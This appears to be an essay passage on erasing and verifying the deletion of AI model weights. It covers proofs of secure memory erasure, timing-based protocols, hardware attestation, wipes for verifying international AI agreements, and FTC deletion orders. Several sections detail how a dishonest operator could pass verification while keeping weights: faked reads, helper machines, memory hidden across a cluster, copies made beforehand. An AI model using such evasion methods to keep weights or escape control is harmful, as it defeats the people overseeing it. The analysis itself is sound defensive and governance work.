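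Accelerators are too expensive to destroy, as one might a drive. At an assumed resale price of $20,000 each, the 800 in the example would be worth $16 million. Destroying them would add very little protection if the owner has already reset them, left them unpowered, and removed the small parts that keep data.

Destruction also creates waste. Swamit Tannu and Prashant Nair estimated in 2022 that making flash storage emits about 0.16 kg of carbon dioxide per gigabyte. At that rate, an 8 TB drive accounts for

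8,000 × 0.16 = 1,280 kg

and replacing a hundred drives early would emit 128 tonnes. Denser chips have probably lowered the figure since then. Shredding also mixes metals and plastics that recyclers could separate more easily from whole drives. These are good reasons to prefer purging where a purge is adequate, and most business data don't justify anything more.

Destroying drives also creates security problems. An owner who ships drives to a shredding company risks losing them, as Morgan Stanley did with its movers. Nobody can read back a shredded drive to check for leftover data, so the owner also loses that evidence. Purging drives on site before destroying them avoids most of both problems but takes some extra work.

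### How long weights stay sensitive

Most models lose value quickly, which is the best argument against expensive erasure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If this trend continued, and computing made up the whole cost of training, the price of matching a $78 million model after *t* months would be

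$78 million × (½)^(t/8)

The estimate falls to $9.8 million after two years, just within the OC4 budget, and to $1.2 million after four years, close to the OC3 budget. An attacker would then have little reason to search old drives for general abilities it could reproduce for the same money. The estimate leaves out falling hardware prices, which would shorten the time, and the attacker's need for data and skilled people, which would lengthen it.

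Attackers can often download a comparable model instead of training one. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. By that measure, a company that retires a drive a year after a model's release is protecting general abilities that have been freely available for about eight months. The short lag also makes slow attacks less attractive. An OC4 operation may take a year and an OC5 operation several, so a team that spent three years probing flash fragments would recover a model at least three years old.

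The four-month figure describes overall performance, and a closed model may keep a longer lead in a particular skill. A stolen copy is also useful in ways that a similar open model isn't. A thief can study it to find weaknesses in the developer's current models, which may share its design and training data. The weights may also contain personal information memorised in training, which doesn't become public when somebody else releases a better model.

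A more serious reply is that a dangerous capability can stay dangerous after it stops being rare. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it doesn't become safe when a second such model appears. The weapon could do as much harm as before, and more people could now cause that harm.

I think the reply is correct about the danger but incomplete as a guide to erasure. The importance of erasing a discarded drive depends on how much one more copy would give an attacker. If anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous skill and no working safeguards, recovering the drive gives an attacker almost nothing new. RAND likewise sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is itself public. But if the open models lack that skill, or their developers removed it before release, the old drive could still be the easiest way to get it, even if the model's other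 abilities have become ordinary.

The type of danger also affects how quickly it fades. When a model finds flaws in software, defenders can use similar models to find and fix the same flaws, so an old copy gradually becomes less useful against updated systems. Vaccines and other biological defences take longer to develop and distribute. An owner should therefore decide how long to treat the weights as sensitive based on the model's most dangerous skill, and review that decision when open models change.

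An owner who can't yet judge this can purge the drives, lock them up for a year or two, and decide whether to sell or destroy them once the open models have caught up or failed to. The drives will lose some resale value in the meantime. They will also need to be guarded and tracked in the inventory, because an unpurged drive could easily be among them.

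## Can erasure be proved to an outsider?

A partner whose licence has ended may have to convince the developer that it has erased the weights, and a company under a court order may have to convince a regulator. Either might claim that a particular device no longer holds the weights, or that no copy exists anywhere. An outsider can collect strong evidence about a particular device, but no test can prove that an ordinary file has no other copy.

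An inspector who watches a company erase a model from its only server can't tell by testing the server whether the company copied the file to a portable drive the night before. Copying a file doesn't alter it, so the server responds the same way to every test whether or not the file was copied. Only evidence about the past could show whether a copy was made, such as reports from guards at the door or a record of network traffic that the company can't edit, and that evidence would have to cover the whole time the file existed.

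### Filling the memory with random numbers

An owner who checks its own drives is looking for mistakes, but an outside verifier must also allow for cheating. A dishonest operator could keep the weights and program the server to return zeros for every read request. The verifier therefore needs to request something that the server can supply only if it has overwritten its memory.

Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), introduced a way to do this for small devices that might carry malicious software:

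1. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device has writable memory.
2. The device writes them over everything it holds.
3. The device sends the bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

Nobody can compress truly random data. If the device secretly keeps *b* bits of old data, it has no room for *b* of the random bits and must guess them. The chance that it guesses them all correctly is

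P = 2⁻ᵇ

For one 4,096-byte block of weights, *b* is 32,768, so the device has no realistic chance. The result holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device return a short checksum of the data. The checksum depends on a key, which is the last part of the random data, so the device has to store everything before it can begin the calculation. With an ordinary hash, the device could compute the result as the data arrived and throw the data away.

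They tried this on a wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and the checksum took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the algorithm. To save time, the verifier can ask for a checksum of randomly chosen blocks. If 1% of the blocks are missing and the verifier checks 512, the chance of noticing is

1 − 0.99⁵¹² ≈ 99.4%

(The paper gives 99.94%, which seems to be a slip.)

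The proof holds even if the attacker controls all the device's software, but the attacker must not be able to change the hardware, since an extra memory chip could hold the old data. The device also needs a little read-only memory for the program that runs the test, and it must have no outside help while the test runs. This last condition is called the isolation assumption.

### A short seed instead of a long message

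If a device has a lot of memory, the verifier would rather send a 32-byte seed and have the device generate the random numbers that fill the memory. This would fail with an ordinary random number generator, because a cheating device could keep the seed, leave the weights in place and regenerate any number when asked.

Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2010), in *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions*, found functions that a device can compute only if it uses a set amount of memory. In his thesis, Kazana describes the resulting test:

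1. The verifier picks a random input and sends it to the device.
2. The device computes the function, which forces it to overwrite nearly all its memory.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer is correct.

If the input and the answer are 256 bits each, the whole exchange takes 512 bits, whatever the size of the memory.

Such a function is built on a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. Each point has a label, which the device computes by hashing the labels of the points that lead to it, so it has to keep those earlier labels until it has used them. Mathematicians study this as a game with pebbles. A pebble on a point means that its label is in memory, and a player can place a pebble on a new point only when all the points leading to it have pebbles. Some graphs can't be completed with fewer than a certain number of pebbles, which sets the minimum memory the device needs. The proof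 treats the hash function's outputs as perfectly random, a common assumption in cryptography.

The drawback is the amount of computing. According to Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, the work grows with the square of the memory. An accelerator with 192 GB has room for six billion 32-byte labels. If the work were simply the square of that number, a chip computing ten billion hashes per second would need

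(6 × 10⁹)² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 3.6 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 114 years

In 2014, Nikolaos Karvelas and Aggelos Kiayias published a much faster design, but it guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. On the same accelerator, that would be 6 GB.

### Help from another machine

A device that can communicate during the test can easily cheat by forwarding the verifier's questions to a helper with plenty of spare memory and passing back the answers. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the device's radio so that it could reach only the verifier. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objected that attackers can get around jamming, which may also be illegal on some radio bands. He also proved, in a standard model of security protocols, that no protocol works if the helper can be as close to the verifier as it likes.

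*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) allows the device to talk to a helper throughout the test instead of requiring isolation, provided that the link to the helper is slow compared with the link to the verifier. The device first fills its memory, either with random data from the verifier or with the labels of a graph, computed from a seed. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations, one at a time, and rejects any answer that arrives too late to have come from the device's own memory. The graph is designed so that recomputing a missing label also takes too long.

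If the device has failed to store a fraction *f* of the filling, its chance of passing *r* rounds is roughly

P = (1 − f)ʳ

With 10% missing, a cheating device has a 0.06% chance of passing 71 rounds. Gil-Pons and colleagues use that many rounds and give a similar formal guarantee that the device has erased at least 90% of its memory, with at most a 0.1% chance that a cheat passes. Guaranteeing 99% erasure takes hundreds of rounds.

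Bursuc and colleagues stress that this kind of proof is not a data-erasure tool, because it isn't designed to stop a forensic laboratory from recovering data. This limitation matters little for an accelerator's main memory, but a flash drive could store every random number it received and still keep old weights in its spare area.

### Tests on three small chips

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran the first side-by-side comparison of these methods on real devices. They programmed seven protocols into three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, the kind of chip found in sensors and household gadgets. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier and communicated with the chips over Bluetooth. The times below use the fastest hash function for each case. The basic chip runs at 25 MHz, and the faster one runs at 48 MHz and has a circuit for hashing.

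| Method | Share erased | Needs isolation? | 2 KB on the basic chip | 8 KB on the faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, then a keyed checksum | All, but with no formal proof | Yes | 2.9 s | 23.2 s |
| Short seed and a memory-hungry function | All | Yes | 10.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias's faster function | 1/32 | Yes | 16.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Random data, then timed questions | 90% | No | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
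| Short seed, then timed questions | 90% | No | 31.1 s | 8.7 s |
| The same with a lighter graph | 90% | No | 18.3 s | 7.2 s |

The seventh protocol, a variant of Perito and Tsudik's, took almost exactly as long as the original. No method was fastest in every test. Sending random data was slow on the faster chip because its newer version of Bluetooth added overhead to every message. The memory-intensive function did well because the memory sizes tested were small, but its computation grows with the square of the memory size, and at 8 KB it was already getting slower relative to the other methods.

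The experiment erased very little memory; a 192 GB accelerator has about 23 million times as much as the largest area tested. The test program also has to stay in memory while it runs. On the basic chip, the code for one hash function took up 22.8 KB, more than ten times the 2 KB that the device erased. Gil-Pons and colleagues say their programs are for measuring speed and would need changes before anyone could rely on them.

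### The test on an accelerator

An accelerator has far more memory than a sensor, but also a much faster connection. Suppose a verifier fills 192 GB of accelerator memory through a 400-gigabit link, which carries 50 GB per second:

192 GB ÷ 50 GB per second ≈ 3.8 seconds

A server with eight such accelerators and 2 TB of host memory has about 3.5 TB to fill, which takes 71 seconds. By the formula above, increasing the rounds of questions to about 1,300 would reduce the unproved part of each accelerator's memory to 1 GB, with the same 0.1% chance of error. At one millisecond each, the rounds would take 1.3 seconds.

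Passing the test would show that the accelerator's main memory held random numbers instead of weights at that moment. The test wouldn't cover host memory, local drives, a network card's flash or the small firmware chips unless the verifier filled those too. It also wouldn't reveal a copy made beforehand. The link that fills the memory in four seconds could have carried the whole 1 TB model to another machine in 20 seconds.

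The time limit may also leave enough time for another machine to help. In one millisecond, a signal in optical fibre can travel 100 km and back, so a server in the next rack could easily store the random numbers and supply them on request. To counter this, the verifier can set a limit of a few microseconds, which is hard to enforce in software, or test every machine in the building at the same time so that none has memory to spare.

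Small amounts of hidden memory add up across a cluster. If each accelerator could hide 10% of its memory, or 19.2 GB, 53 of them could hold the complete 1 TB model. A guarantee good enough for removing malicious software from one sensor is therefore too weak for weights spread over hundreds of chips.

One modest use of the method, which doesn't depend on any of this, is wiping a rented machine before returning it. The customer usually controls the machine's software, so they can fill the accelerators' memory with random numbers and read them back. This protects the weights from the next customer even if the provider forgets to reset the machine.

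### Signed statements from the hardware

Attested erasure relies on a trusted part of the device, rather than on a test that the device can pass only by erasing its memory. A protected circuit holds a signing key that ordinary software can't read. The circuit checks that the memory has been erased, then signs a statement that includes a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) uses this principle to prove erasure, software updates and resets on low-end devices, with only a small amount of extra circuitry. A drive built to the L.O.C.K. design could sign a statement about its encryption keys in a similar way.

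A signed statement is quick and can cover places that an outsider can't reach, such as the fuses that hold a drive's root key. But the verifier has to trust whoever designed and made the circuit. For a company returning leased hardware, trusting the manufacturer may be acceptable. It is harder for a government inspecting another government's data centre. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem for such uses. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and TEEs are trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can sign statements about what they run.)

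### Memory wipes in agreements between states

If states agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the others were not secretly running or training forbidden models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with serious effort, compliance with rules on data centres could be verified within a few years. One scheme it describes needs special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked.

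Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system of this kind. Network taps, devices that copy the signals on a cable, produce hashes of the traffic at the monitored servers. The inspecting state can later choose records at random, and a sealed facility checks what the servers were doing without revealing business secrets. Memory wiping, one of several supporting measures, is meant to remove any undeclared model or result that a server might carry from one job to the next.

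Cankaya assumes that both sides have the most advanced hacking abilities in the world, and trusts no chip from the other side, even after an inspection. Guards, cameras or sensors have to watch the building all the time. A single test need not be perfect, because a state that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid being caught even once. If each wipe had a 20% chance of exposing a hidden model, independently of the others, the model would have an 11% chance of surviving ten wipes unnoticed. A wrong answer may come from a faulty memory chip rather than cheating, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate.

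The most detailed public tests are in *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey from the engineering firm Amodo Design. The post uses the seed-and-questions method of Bursuc and colleagues. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, the program wiped over 1,900 MB of 2 GB of memory, along with an attached drive. The next tests used NVIDIA H200 accelerators, where filling 130 GiB as a single graph would have taken a server's main processor about 61 hours, because it had to compute roughly 2,000 labels for each one it could use. Dividing the memory into smaller graphs made the process much faster.

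From these measurements, samdorey estimates 43 minutes for one tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system, excluding its disks. The streaming example took only seconds, but here the tray has to compute the data that fills it. Including 15 TB of disks raises the estimate to about a day. One drive tested was advertised at 4,000 MB per second but averaged only about 160 MB per second over a full terabyte, because its fast cache soon filled up. The published times correct an earlier version of the post, which had left out one of the security requirements.

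An ordinary operating system decides where data go and may move them unnoticed from memory to disk, so the test needs a stripped-down system. That system can't overwrite itself, so some memory stays unwiped. The aim is to keep this below 1 GiB per machine, but about 930 machines with 1 GiB each could hide the whole 1 TB model. All machines must be wiped at the same time, or the operator can move data from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and *Memory Wipes* leaves open how to wipe it. Nobody appears to have published a test on a complete data centre.

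Traffic records could help detect copies that leave a cluster before a wipe. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside, plus a gateway to block signals hidden in the timing or format of messages. This is still a design, and they expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The taps would record only what crossed those cables after installation, so a state that had copied the weights to a drive before joining the agreement could pass every wipe check and still keep its model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), another version of the proposal, explicitly leaves out undeclared computers.

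### Certified deletion with quantum states

Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state can't be copied perfectly. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this property in 2020 to design encryption with certified deletion. Slides from the 2023 QCrypt conference summarise the requirements as encryption plus "unclonability".

In a simple version, the sender encodes bits in single particles, such as photons, and prepares each particle in one of two ways. Some particles carry the encrypted message and the rest are checks, but the recipient can't tell which are which. Measuring a particle in the wrong way gives a random result and destroys the information. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the way that suits the checks and sends the results to the sender as a certificate. This gives correct results for the checks and destroys the message, so the recipient can't read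 it even after obtaining the key. A recipient who instead measured the particles to keep the message would get each check right only half the time, so the chance of passing 100 checks would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

This doesn't help with an existing weight file, because anyone with access could already have copied its ordinary bits, and converting the file to quantum form now would leave any copies in place. A partner would also have to turn the weights back into ordinary numbers to run the model on an accelerator, and could copy them then. The QCrypt slides cover schemes in which a server computes on data without reading them and can later prove deletion, but running a large model that way would need quantum computers far beyond any that exist.

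### What regulators have accepted

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models without requiring them to use any of this technology. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has issued such orders to companies that built models with data they should not have had or kept.

| Company and year | What the order covers | Evidence of deletion |
|---|---|---|
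| Everalbum, a photo app, 2021 | Models and algorithms developed with users' photos or face data | Written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Models and algorithms developed with data its app collected from children without parental consent | Written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, 2023 | Photos from its facial-recognition system, and models and algorithms derived from them | Sworn statement, plus instructions to outside companies to delete their copies and confirm in writing |
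| Gravy Analytics, a location-data broker, 2025 | Past location data and products derived from them, including models | Written statement |

The Everalbum order shows how much the FTC relies on a company's word. The FTC complained, among other things, that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts and then kept them. Under the order, the FTC still accepted a statement from Everalbum as evidence of deletion, but a false statement could now lead to prosecution.

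The Rite Aid order does the most to find other copies, because outside suppliers had provided the facial-recognition technology. It also requires independent assessments, but these cover the company's security programme, not whether the models are gone. None of the four orders requires file hashes, drive serial numbers or a technical test by an outsider.

No regulator appears to have ordered the deletion of a leading general-purpose language model. In the largest related case, a 2025 copyright settlement with book authors, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but it did not have to delete any models. An order to delete a large model's weights would be much harder to check than the FTC's earlier deletion orders, because there could be hundreds of copies, each worth a great deal to anyone who kept it.

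### Statements, audits and cryptographic evidence

Sworn statements can cover copies of the weights anywhere in the world, which no test of a device can do, although they seem weak compared with a mathematical proof. The table below compares what each kind of evidence would probably catch. "Audit" means an independent examiner with access to the company's systems, records and staff.

| What went wrong | Sworn statement | Independent audit | Cryptographic evidence |
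|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the erasure | Only if the signer checks | Yes | Yes, on the devices tested |
| A drive kept data in its spare area | No | Only if a laboratory opens a sample | No, unless trusted hardware covers that area |
| The company forgot a backup | No | Often, from inventories and logs | No |
| A partner kept a copy | Only if the order covers partners | If the audit extends to them | No |
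| Someone hid a copy on purpose | No, though it deters some people | Sometimes | No |

A sworn statement can be honest but wrong. It is perjury only if the person making it doesn't believe it. In 2016, a manager at Morgan Stanley could have sworn in good faith that a contractor had wiped the company's drives, and been wrong. A statement is more useful if the person making it supervised the work and lists what they checked. The threat of a perjury charge works best against deliberate cheating. A hidden copy is of little use to a company unless somebody runs it, and every employee who knows about it could report it.

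Audits are the best of the three at finding forgotten copies, since an auditor can compare the inventory with access logs, repair records and cloud bills. But they are expensive and intrusive, and the auditor sees the systems only for a limited time. An auditor paid by the company may also be reluctant to search thoroughly. A regulator can reduce that problem by choosing the auditor.

Cryptographic evidence is the only kind that works when the verifier distrusts everybody at the company, but it applies to the narrowest question. I would use it for machines that stay in service after holding somebody else's weights, such as a partner's accelerators, where the main worry is what remains in memory. When a company is ordered to delete a model, an audit strengthens its sworn statement much more than a memory test does. The regulator should ask for the audit before the erasure begins, because the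 logs and drives that could lead to other copies may disappear with the weights.
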